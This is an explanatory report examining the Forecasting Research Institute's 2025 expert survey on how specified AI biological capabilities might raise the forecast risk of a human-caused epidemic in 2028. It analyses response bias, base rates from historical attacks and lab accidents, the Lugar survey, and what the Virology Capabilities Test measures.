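# Expert forecasts of human-caused epidemics if language models gain specified biological capabilities

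## What did the 2025 survey ask, and who answered it?

In a survey that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, the median expert in biology or biosecurity gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI language models could match a top team of virologists at working out why laboratory experiments go wrong.

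The survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to get better probability estimates for important public decisions. Its earlier work includes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress and nuclear risk, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, FRI's post releasing the results. FRI describes the survey as the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons.

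By late 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did well on several tests of biological knowledge. Specialists in biosecurity (work to prevent the escape or misuse of dangerous organisms) disagreed about how much this mattered. Laboratory biology also depends on practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Seth Donoughe, one of the study's authors, said in a TIME story reposted by Wish Pittsburgh that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups, and that AI could make that expertise available to many more people. FRI wanted to quantify how much such a change would raise the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) presents the full study. FRI describes it as a preprint, a paper released before peer review, in its announcement, *Forecasting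 Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

### Superforecasters, medians and baselines

Alongside the 46 experts, FRI surveyed 22 superforecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to events such as elections, wars and treaties and are scored once the outcome is known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research popularized the term, is one of the study's thirteen authors. FRI chose the superforecasters for their results on geopolitical questions, so they had no special knowledge of virology, but they had practice at estimating probabilities from scattered evidence and a track record that most subject experts lack.

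That record is only limited evidence of skill at this kind of forecast. Tournament scores come from many questions with known answers, whereas a forecast of 0.3% for a single year is almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecaster who said 0.3% and one who said 1.5% will both look about right, because they put the chance of no such epidemic at 99.7% and 98.5%.

FRI reports its results as medians. The median is the middle forecast when all the forecasts are put in order or, with 46 of them, the point halfway between the 23rd and the 24th. It is useful for very small probabilities because a single high forecast can pull the mean well above what most experts believe. If 45 experts answered 0.3% and one answered 20%, the mean would be about 0.73%, but the median would still be 0.3%. However, the median doesn't show that one expert was alarmed or how much the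 others disagree, and disagreement on questions like this can be very large. In a later FRI survey of 77 people, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked about a similar event in 2028. The median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

"The median expert" is whoever gave the middle answer to a question, and that may be a different person for each question. The headline comparison of medians may therefore not match how much a typical expert's forecast changed. In a hypothetical group of three, one expert forecasts 0.1% with or without the assumed AI capability, another goes from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the last goes from 1% to 2%. The group's median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the expert with the middle increase only doubled their forecast. The published medians show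 how the middle of the group moved, but without the individual answers they don't establish that experts think the risk would be five times higher.

FRI uses "baseline" for the forecast that respondents gave with no condition attached. That forecast is for 2028 as they expected it to be, so it includes the AI models that existed when they answered and any further progress they expected. The 0.3% is therefore not a forecast for a world without AI.

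A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives on the assumption that a stated condition holds. The rules of probability tie it to the baseline. Write E for the epidemic and C for the condition, say that models match the top virologists by early 2026. Then for any one respondent:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

The baseline is an average of the forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the respondent thinks the condition is. Take someone whose own answers were 0.3% and 1.5%. If they thought the condition had a 10% chance of coming true, their forecast for a world where it fails would have to be about 0.17%. At 5% it would be about 0.24%. At 20% it would be zero, and above 20% their answers would contradict each other. Most of the experts expected the capabilities in question to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so they presumably gave low odds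 to early 2026, and for them the baseline would be fairly close to a forecast without the early breakthrough. It would still include a good deal of ordinary AI progress. (Group medians need not obey the formula, since it holds person by person.)

A forecaster told to assume that models match top virologists by early 2026 also learns that AI has advanced faster than they expected. They may reasonably infer that models have improved at other things too, or that governments are further behind. The difference between the conditional and baseline forecasts can include the effects of these other changes, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of the named capability alone.

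### Who the experts were

FRI drew on several different communities, as it sets out in a summary memo, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts included:

- faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories;
- members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a body that brings together researchers who design and modify biological systems;
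- people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity;
- researchers at think tanks that specialise in biosecurity.

Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, meaning hands-on work with cells, chemicals and living organisms. Another 11 (24%) reported expertise only in biosecurity, and 8 (17%) only in wet-lab biology. Most of the 46 (78%) held a doctorate. The most common area of study was some branch of biology (46%), followed by medicine (26%).

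This mix suits the purpose better than either group alone would have. Forecasters need to judge whether a novice could get a difficult procedure to work, which bench scientists can do, and who would want to try, which is closer to a biosecurity analyst's work. Over half the respondents reported some expertise in both areas. The categories are self-reported, though, and don't show how many respondents had worked with viruses. The sample also leans towards people with a professional interest in the danger, since 38 of the 46 respondents reported biosecurity expertise and only eight were purely laboratory biologists.

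This breakdown does not cover expertise in AI. Some respondents will have had it, particularly those from the AI and biosecurity workshops, but they did not have to demonstrate it to forecast when language models would reach a given level. Both experts and superforecasters predicted that several capabilities would arrive years later than they did.

### The questions

Respondents first estimated the baseline probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered the conditional questions afterwards, according to TIME. This order may have affected their answers, because someone who has just written down 0.3% is likely to treat the next answer as an adjustment to it, and might have given a different figure if asked only the conditional question.

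FRI then gave them thirteen capability scenarios. In each one, respondents assumed that language models had reached a specified result and gave a new probability for the same event. In the best-known scenario, AI does at least as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or a model solves practical problems that come up in virology experiments. Another scenario concerned strong performance on long written answers to questions about biological threats. These scenarios describe results on written tests, which don't directly measure success in the laboratory. FRI also asked about a laboratory outcome, in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

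In its memo, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the chart of results as showing the risk in 2028 if models achieved certain results in the first quarter of 2026. The caption in the release post instead places the evaluation in that quarter, so a model could have reached the mark somewhat earlier. Under either wording, at least 21 months separate the assumed test result from the start of 2028. Respondents had to give one number that allowed for models improving further and spreading more widely in that time, for someone with bad intentions having longer to act, and for defences improving too.

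Respondents also forecast when each capability would arrive, which separates how dangerous they thought it would be from how soon they expected it. An expert could find the VCT result alarming but expect it to be ten years away, so it would hardly affect their baseline forecast for 2028. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later compared human teams with models on the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

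The remaining questions were about safeguards. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, then said how their forecast would change under two sets of protections. The first would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and alter a model's internal parameters (its "weights"), and to protect against jailbreaking, which means coaxing a model into answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Under the second, major economies would legally require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check who their customers are and what they are ordering. Respondents also considered the two together, and the median expert's forecast then returned close to the baseline.

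Neither the memo nor the release post reports whether FRI paid respondents, or whether respondents saw or discussed one another's forecasts before giving their own. If the 46 respondents discussed their forecasts, those forecasts may not be independent, because people in a group that talks tend to converge.

Donoughe, a co-author of the forecasting study, also worked on the VCT. People who help build a test have some reason to hope that its scores matter, and the headline figure of 1.5% concerns this test. The concern seems modest, though. Several of the other capabilities produced increases of about the same size, so the general finding would hold without the VCT question.

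### Does "human-caused" include accidents?

FRI's memo and release post both describe the event as a "human-caused epidemic (causing >100,000 deaths)", and the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses nearly the same words. The phrase could cover a terrorist attack, a state weapons programme, or a laboratory worker who is infected at work and spreads the disease outside. None of these texts specifies whether an accidental release counts, or whether all the deaths must fall within the calendar year.

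The language around the survey suggests that "human-caused" refers to deliberate attacks. FRI introduces the study as one about bioweapon use, and Donoughe spoke to TIME about the expertise needed to cause a pandemic intentionally. But "human-caused" is broader than "deliberate", and the survey could have used "deliberate" if it was meant to cover only attacks.

In FRI's later survey, Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include both accidental and intentional releases. This is decent evidence of what the term meant in the 2025 survey, because the same institute ran both surveys and Bridget Williams worked on both. It is not proof, because FRI evidently rewrote the event between the surveys. The later question also counts an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage, even if it kills fewer than 100,000 people.

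Other forecasting groups have dealt with the ambiguity by specifying which events count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* counts both accidental and intentional releases, but only of engineered organisms. It would exclude the escape of an unmodified natural virus from a freezer, which FRI's phrase, read literally, would include.

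Whether forecasters count accidents or only attacks affects the baseline a great deal, mainly because of COVID-19. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked 168 experts where the pandemic came from. On average they gave a 77% probability to a natural origin in animals (the median was 90%), which leaves 23% for other explanations, including a research accident. COVID-19 is therefore a possible recent case, with a death toll far above the threshold, for forecasters who count accidents, but it is irrelevant to the baseline for those who count only attacks.

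The definition also affects what the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means. Suppose that accidents count, and that a respondent attributes 0.2 percentage points of their 0.3% to accidents in professional laboratories, which a better chatbot would do little to increase. The remaining risk then rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, which is thirteenfold. If the question covered only deliberate attacks, the same answers would mean a fivefold rise. The split is hypothetical, but it shows that two respondents could give identical numbers while holding different views about the effect of AI. It is safest to describe the 2025 results as forecasts of "human-caused" epidemics, because FRI's published description doesn't support narrowing that to "bioterrorism" in a newspaper summary. The TIME story also replaced "epidemic" with "pandemic", although an epidemic could kill 100,000 people within one country or region.

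### The 3% response rate

FRI asked about 1,500 experts to take part, and 46 (3%) completed the survey, according to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do the most good. FRI had told the experts to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and acknowledged that this may have put people off. The critic's post, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, concludes that nobody should change their mind much because of the results.

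The mechanism behind the objection is plausible. Fifteen hours is roughly two working days, and a molecular biologist who thinks AI-assisted epidemics are a fringe worry may be less willing to give up that much time than one who worries about them a great deal. If that happened, the forecasts were higher than those of the 1,500 would have been. Sceptics might instead have taken part to correct the alarmists, but that seems less likely. The statistics in the memo don't show whether either happened. FRI's chart gives a 95% confidence interval around each median, which reflects the chance variation in drawing a small sample but not any difference between the people who answered and those who declined.

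The range of fields partly answers the objection. FRI recruited well beyond people who already worked on catastrophic risk, and the critic grants that its sampling was far less biased than in the institute's earlier work. For a 2023 publication, FRI had surveyed 80 experts on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), of whom 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and only 12 were graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. But a broad invitation list protects against bias only if the people who accept resemble those invited, and because 97% declined, the two groups could differ a lot. Respondents with biosecurity expertise outnumbered those without it by more than four to one.

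The superforecasters' results are stronger evidence that worried volunteers did not badly inflate the expert figures. FRI picked the superforecasters for their accuracy in geopolitics, not their concern about engineered viruses, yet their results were similar to the experts'. If worried volunteers had badly inflated the expert figures, the two groups would probably have differed visibly. Agreement was not guaranteed. In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the subject of *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 89 superforecasters and the experts were far apart on biological risk. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2022 questions were different and reached much further into the future.

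The superforecasters' answers are weaker support than a second independent survey would be. Both groups read the same scenarios, and scenarios about dangerous capabilities tend to raise anyone's estimates. Superforecasters who know little virology may also rely on specialists' opinions and so repeat any bias in them. The sample was also small, with only 22 superforecasters.

The critic prefers a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of the 25 biosecurity experts approached took part. That 52% response rate is far better, but 13 people is a very small sample, and seven of them considered themselves highly knowledgeable about synthetic biological warfare agents. The critic also recommends a large survey of virologists, which would deal with the selection problem. But as one commenter on the post pointed out, virologists have no particular skill at judging AI, and it might be more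 useful to ask them about single steps, such as whether a beginner could carry out a key technique, than about the overall danger.

For the 2025 figures, I would put more doubt on the level than the critic's opponents might like and less than the critic does.

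## Does the historical record support a baseline of 0.3% a year?

The historical record offers a check on how high the forecasts are that doesn't depend on who agreed to take the survey. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. No deliberate epidemic on this scale has occurred since 1945. Eighty years without one is consistent with a rate of 0.3% a year and, less closely, with 1.5%, so the record does little to show which is right. If accidental epidemics are included, 0.3% seems low.

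### Attacks since 1945

Nobody has confirmed a deliberate epidemic since 1945 that killed anywhere near 100,000 people. The best-known biological attacks killed few people or none. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed none. In June 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax near Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and the attack failed, according to *Rare Events* (2009), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the eastern United States by the usual count, though JASON gives seven.

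Anthrax almost never spreads between people, so neither of the anthrax attacks could have grown into an epidemic. The three cases are good evidence that some people want to use disease as a weapon, but much weaker evidence about how often such people could start an outbreak that spreads by itself.

Starting the count before 1945 would not clearly add an event. Frischknecht estimates in *The History of Biological Warfare* that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in warfare in the 20th century, mainly in Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. On that estimate, even Japan's repeated attacks over several years killed too few people to meet FRI's threshold.

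The count includes only confirmed events, and the historical record has gaps. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) found that some supposed attacks never took place or have little evidence behind them. A press summary of the review, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), adds that illicit use was more common than many people realise, although its effects were fairly limited. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be hard to miss, but investigators could mistake a deliberate one for a natural one. The best available count of attacks that caused an epidemic of that size is still zero.

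### Eighty years without an event

The arithmetic in this part is this report's own. Take the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, and suppose that each had the same chance p of a deliberate epidemic above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all of them without one is:

(1 − p)^80

The chance of eight decades without such an epidemic is 79% at a rate of 0.3% a year and 30% at 1.5%. The record is therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who initially found the two rates equally plausible should now put about 72% on the lower one and 28% on the higher one. This is a modest shift, and it would take roughly 250 years without such an epidemic to bring the odds to 20 to 1.

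This compares two possible values for the historical rate. It does not test the experts' conditional forecast of 1.5%. That forecast assumes that language models have the specified biological capabilities, which could be true for only the last few months of the 80 years.

Dividing the number of events in the historical record by the number of years gives a rate of zero. This is a poor forecast because it treats anything that hasn't happened yet as impossible. Statisticians have several methods that avoid this problem.

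The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an event and one without to the real data:

(0 + 1) / (80 + 2) = 1.2% a year

JASON gives the same formula for draws from an urn that may contain black balls as well as white ones. After N white balls in a row, the estimated chance that the next is white is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The formula starts from the assumption (a "prior") that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This is a strange assumption for epidemics, because before looking at any history, the forecaster would expect a catastrophe every other year on average and see only a 1% chance that the annual rate was below 1%. Eighty years without a catastrophe reduce the estimated annual chance from 50% to 1.2%, but the starting assumption still affects the estimate.

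The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an event and half a non-event:

(0 + 0.5) / (80 + 1) = 0.6% a year

Jeffreys wanted a starting assumption, or prior, that would lead to the same conclusions whichever scale the statistician used to express the unknown rate. His prior puts more weight than Laplace's on rates near 0% and 100%, and gives about a 6% chance that the rate is below 1%. It is still a high starting point for this event. The resulting estimate is half of Laplace's from the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

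Calculating an upper bound on the annual rate doesn't require a prior. At the 95% upper bound, the chance of 80 years without such an epidemic would be only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^80 = 0.05 gives 3.7% a year. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record, but 3.7% isn't an estimate of the likely rate. The record also sets no lower limit, because a rate of one in a million a year would almost certainly have produced the same result.

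The baseline of 0.3% is lower than both the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates. I don't think this is strong evidence against it, since a forecaster who knows that few groups have tried, and that those groups achieved little, has good reason to start well below either estimate. Both estimates also assume that the chance was the same every year, but it has changed. The United States and the Soviet Union built large biological weapons programmes during the Cold War, a treaty banned such weapons in 1972, and the number of people who can work with viruses has grown since. Using only the most recent 50 years to allow for these changes raises the Laplace estimate to 1.9% and the Jeffreys estimate to 1.0%, but only because there are fewer years without such an epidemic to count.

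### If accidents count

FRI's phrase "human-caused" probably includes accidents. That brings in two disputed cases, the influenza of 1977 and COVID-19.

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China and spread around the world. Viruses of this type had stopped circulating in humans in 1957. Influenza genes change steadily as the virus passes between people, yet the new strain was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the most likely explanation is a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* also attributes the outbreak to probable human negligence. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, however, points out that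 nobody has confirmed the laboratory theories.

People would have caused the 1977 outbreak whether it began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, so the death toll matters more here than the exact origin. Infections were mostly mild in people under 21, and the excess deaths were largely among older people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, which treats the accidental release as established, reports that estimates of the global toll vary widely. It is therefore uncertain whether the outbreak passes the threshold of 100,000 deaths.

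With COVID-19, the only doubt is about the cause. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 superforecasters debated the question for about ten weeks. Together they gave a 74% chance to natural spread from an animal, 25% to a research accident and 1% to anything else, including deliberate release. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey had a similar average.

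The 25% combines the forecasts of two groups. Ten of the 54 forecasters thought an accident was the most likely cause, and the majority still disagreed with them after the discussion. Good Judgment also defined accidents broadly, including cases where a researcher catches a natural virus during fieldwork. Some people would hesitate to call an epidemic that began this way human-caused, since the virus would never have been in a laboratory.

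Counting even one event makes a large difference. The simple frequency goes from zero to 1 in 80, or 1.25% a year. This table shows how the other estimates change:

| Events counted in 80 years | Simple frequency | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 7.7% |

A single event also changes which of the two rates fits the record better. Exactly one event in 80 years is about 1.9 times as likely at 1.5% a year as at 0.3%.

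A forecaster can count COVID-19 as a fraction of an event, equal to the probability that a research accident caused it. A 25% chance gives a quarter of an event in 80 years, or 0.31% a year, which is almost exactly the median expert's baseline. I wouldn't read much into the match, because the calculation leaves out the 1977 influenza, deliberate attacks, and kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. To stay at 0.3%, a respondent who counted accidents and agreed with the superforecasters about COVID-19 would need some reason to think 2028 will be safer than the average past year.

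Respondents who were surer that COVID-19 had a natural origin would have less difficulty reconciling it with a baseline of 0.3%. The median expert in that institute's survey, for instance, put the probability of a natural origin at 90%. If the remaining 10% all went to a research accident, COVID-19 would contribute only about 0.13% a year. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of known incidents, finds a clear but small risk from laboratory accidents and a hard-to-quantify risk from weapons development. These findings are compatible with a baseline of 0.3%, but also with one several times higher.

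### The Lugar survey

Experts have made forecasts like these before. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and arms control, and 85 completed it. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these probabilities for the following ten years:

| Type of attack | Median | Mean |
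|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major portion of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

The means add up to about 1.3, so on average the experts expected at least one of the four kinds of attack within the decade. The sum is valid even if the risks are connected. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that none of these attacks had happened almost twenty years later, and judged the experts' predictions poor.

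The biological forecast looks less bad by itself. The median expert gave a 20% chance of an attack in ten years, and so an 80% chance of the quiet decade that followed. The stronger evidence of overestimation comes from all four forecasts together and from the higher answers. Booker and colleagues show this with the same formula as the 80-year calculation. If the chance of an attack were 15% in each five-year period, four quiet periods in a row would occur 52% of the time, but at 55% they would occur only 4% of the time. Booker and colleagues also used the lack of attacks to update the average ten-year forecast of a nuclear attack, which fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. As with epidemics, a short run of quiet years lowers a high starting estimate only slowly.

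Some experts may have answered without estimating a probability. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the range just below and 3.7% in the range just above. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, and such answers would raise the mean for an unlikely event.

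Lugar's survey can't be compared directly with FRI's. Its 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% a year, seven times the 2025 baseline, but it covers biological attacks with "numerous" deaths, which might mean a few dozen. Lugar picked experts whose opinions he valued, warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, and hoped it would draw more attention to the spread of weapons. His survey had a much higher response rate than FRI's, 64% against 3%, but that doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

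The survey also shows that such numbers can be misreported after publication. A 2005 paper, quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) in a list of works that cite Lugar, presents his worldwide figures as the chance of attacks on the United States.

Other forecasts from the period were harder to examine. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon in an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticized the commission's report, which was over 100 pages long, for not explaining how it had reached this conclusion, apart from mentioning conversations with experts.

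These failures are some reason to suspect that people who work on unconventional weapons overestimate how often others will use them. But we can't infer from them how far to lower FRI's baseline, because the same quiet twenty years could have followed a forecast that was twice too high or one that was a hundred times too high.

### Can an unprecedented event have a base rate?

A more basic objection is that none of these calculations has a sound reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster computes a base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, or derive the probability from a reliable model of how the event comes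 about. Without either, the forecaster can only ask people to trust a personal judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of human extinction from AI because they think past cases are useless for this purpose and no good theory exists. Their objection is weaker for epidemics, because there have been biological attacks, laboratory accidents and many natural epidemics, and they themselves describe the uniqueness of an event as a matter of degree. But forecasters still have to choose which past cases to use, and for a deliberate epidemic that choice can change the estimate enormously.

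Deaths from terrorist attacks of all kinds roughly follow a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer by a steady factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. In a published fit to 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006, that factor is about 24. JASON used the fit to estimate a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 within ten years. This report's extrapolation of the fit to 100,000 deaths gives around 0.005% a year, which is about 60 times lower than FRI's baseline and about 250 times lower than the Laplace estimate.

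I think this figure is far too low for epidemics. It comes from extending the pattern to attacks 36 times deadlier than the worst one in the data, and most terrorists used bombs and guns, which can't spread from one victim to the next. JASON warns that such a fit could greatly underestimate the risk from a type of weapon missing from the data. But counting only mass-casualty epidemics leaves no cases, so the estimate then depends heavily on the prior.

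JASON also doubted that better models would solve the problem. The US Department of Defense had asked the group whether catastrophic terrorism could be anticipated. JASON replied that nobody can validate a model of events that have never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists also react to the defences a government builds in response to a forecast, which makes forecasting harder.

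A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it takes around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of telling which forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If every question had a true probability of 0.3%, somewhat more than a thousand forecasts would be enough, but at one forecast a year for a single kind of epidemic, that would still take more than a thousand years.

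The best reply is that governments have to decide with or without an estimate. A government that pays for disease surveillance, or chooses not to, is acting as if the risk were above or below some level, even if nobody states that level. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) argues that such estimates can guide long-term planning, emergency response and insurance. JASON was also less negative than its remark about validation suggests. It recommended collecting data on hoaxes, failed attempts and small attacks, which are common enough to study, and testing whether they help predict larger events.

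An explicit number also lets other people find mistakes in a forecast. Booker and colleagues could examine Lugar's forecasts two decades later and notice that suspiciously many answers were around 50%, because he had published the questions and the spread of replies. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of this, since they don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. They are concerned about governments imposing burdens on people based on a number that nobody can explain.

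For the baseline, forecasters can at least show others how many events they counted, over what period, and how far they adjusted the result. Someone who disagrees can change the count and see how the estimate changes. The exercise is worthwhile because even if an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, an annual chance of 0.3% would mean an average of 300 deaths a year, and 1.5% would mean 1,500. A safeguard that is justified at 300 deaths a year is also justified at 1,500, so it does not have to wait until someone settles which figure is right.

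## How much did the assumed AI capabilities raise the forecasts?

An expert can be wrong about the historical rate of epidemics and still be right that a certain kind of AI would multiply it. For the capability questions, respondents assumed that language models had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026, then gave a new probability for an epidemic in 2028. The assumed results ranged from high scores on written tests to practical success by people with no laboratory training. In its summaries of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

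| Assumed capability | Median expert forecast for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best of five virology teams on the VCT | 1.5% | 5 |
| Several other capabilities | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus | 1.25% | about 4 |

The superforecasters' results were similar, according to FRI's release post, which gives no separate figures for them.

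A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% takes the chance of an epidemic from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 67. A forecaster who gave both answers and thought AI caused the whole increase would be attributing 80% of the risk in that scenario to AI.

The rise may be smaller for a typical capability. FRI's chart covers only six of the thirteen capabilities, and if the other seven raised forecasts less, the fivefold rise applies only to the most worrying ones. The highest of thirteen medians also tends to be inflated by chance, because each median comes from a small sample. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the median reached 1.5% for several capabilities.

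### How much did individuals disagree?

With 46 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median, like those in FRI's chart, runs roughly from the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th-lowest. A randomly drawn expert's answer is as likely to be above the true median of all experts as below it, like a coin toss, and 46 tosses give between 17 and 29 heads about 95% of the time.

The width of that interval depends on how much the forecasts near the median differed. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the baseline forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the 2025 forecasts had a similar spread and became gradually less common away from the median, the interval around the 0.3% baseline would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.6%.

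The increase is probably more reliable than either forecast alone, because the same experts gave both forecasts. If FRI happened to recruit unusually worried experts, both medians would be too high, but the ratio between them might still be about right.

The forecasts varied much more between experts than between scenarios. The assumed VCT result multiplied the median by 5, while in the later survey the 75th-percentile forecast was 200 times the 25th. If AI multiplied every forecast by five, a respondent at 0.005% would go to 0.025%, still far below the median baseline, and one at 1% would go to 5%, well above the raised median of 1.5%.

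The 15 respondents whom Parry and colleagues identified as the best at predicting the results of a laboratory trial also disagreed. The middle half of their epidemic forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Götting and colleagues published the VCT, a 322-question test, in April 2025. SecureBio developed it to cover basic knowledge, image interpretation, and tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn by doing and seldom write down.

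*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning models in the sciences, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

The experts' low score is useful mainly for comparing the models with trained people on the same questions. It doesn't mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories. The test is deliberately difficult, and at work a virologist can look at the sample again, repeat a step or ask a colleague.

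The VCT also leaves out several things that matter for the epidemic forecast. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so a high score isn't direct evidence that a model could help with a weapon. A written test also can't measure manual skill. And whoever wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong and chosen which details to mention, whereas a beginner might miss the problem or describe it too badly for even an excellent adviser to help.

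The test therefore measures how good a model's advice is when someone asks a well-informed question. To forecast epidemics from a VCT score, respondents had to judge for themselves whether people could follow the advice, how many would want to cause harm, and what else might stop them. Experts who agreed on what a score means could still give very different forecasts because they differed on these judgments.

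### Why did a test score produce a higher forecast than a laboratory result?

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The second forecast seems like it should be higher, because the influenza scenario assumes that AI helps beginners in the laboratory, whereas a high test score only suggests that it might.

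For a single respondent, the two answers would be hard to defend. Suppose that any AI able to help half of non-experts make influenza virus could also match the top team on the VCT, but not the reverse. The forecast for the VCT scenario is then an average of two cases, one where AI can also provide the laboratory help and one where it can't. If the respondent thinks the first case has a 20% chance, their forecast for the second must be x, where:

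1.5% = 0.2 × 1.25% + 0.8 × x

This gives x ≈ 1.56%. The respondent would be claiming that AI is more dangerous when it can't help beginners make a virus than when it can.

Group medians don't have to follow this formula. But if every expert had put the influenza forecast at or above the VCT forecast, the influenza median would also have been at or above the VCT median. It was lower, so if the same experts answered both questions, at least one of them gave a lower forecast for influenza than for VCT.

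One expert's answer might explain the difference between the two scenarios. People tend to give round numbers, so the two middle answers may have been 1% and 1.5%, which would make the median 1.25%. If the expert who answered 1% had answered 1.5% instead, the median would have been 1.5% and the two scenarios would have tied. Thirteen scenarios also make 78 pairs, so it would not be surprising if a few were in the wrong order by chance.

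Chance can easily explain a gap of 0.25 percentage points, but not why the influenza forecast wasn't far higher than the VCT forecast.

Respondents may never have compared the two. FRI reports the influenza forecasts with the questions about safeguards and charts them separately from the test results. The survey took many hours, so someone who wrote 1.5% in one part may not have looked back at it when answering another.

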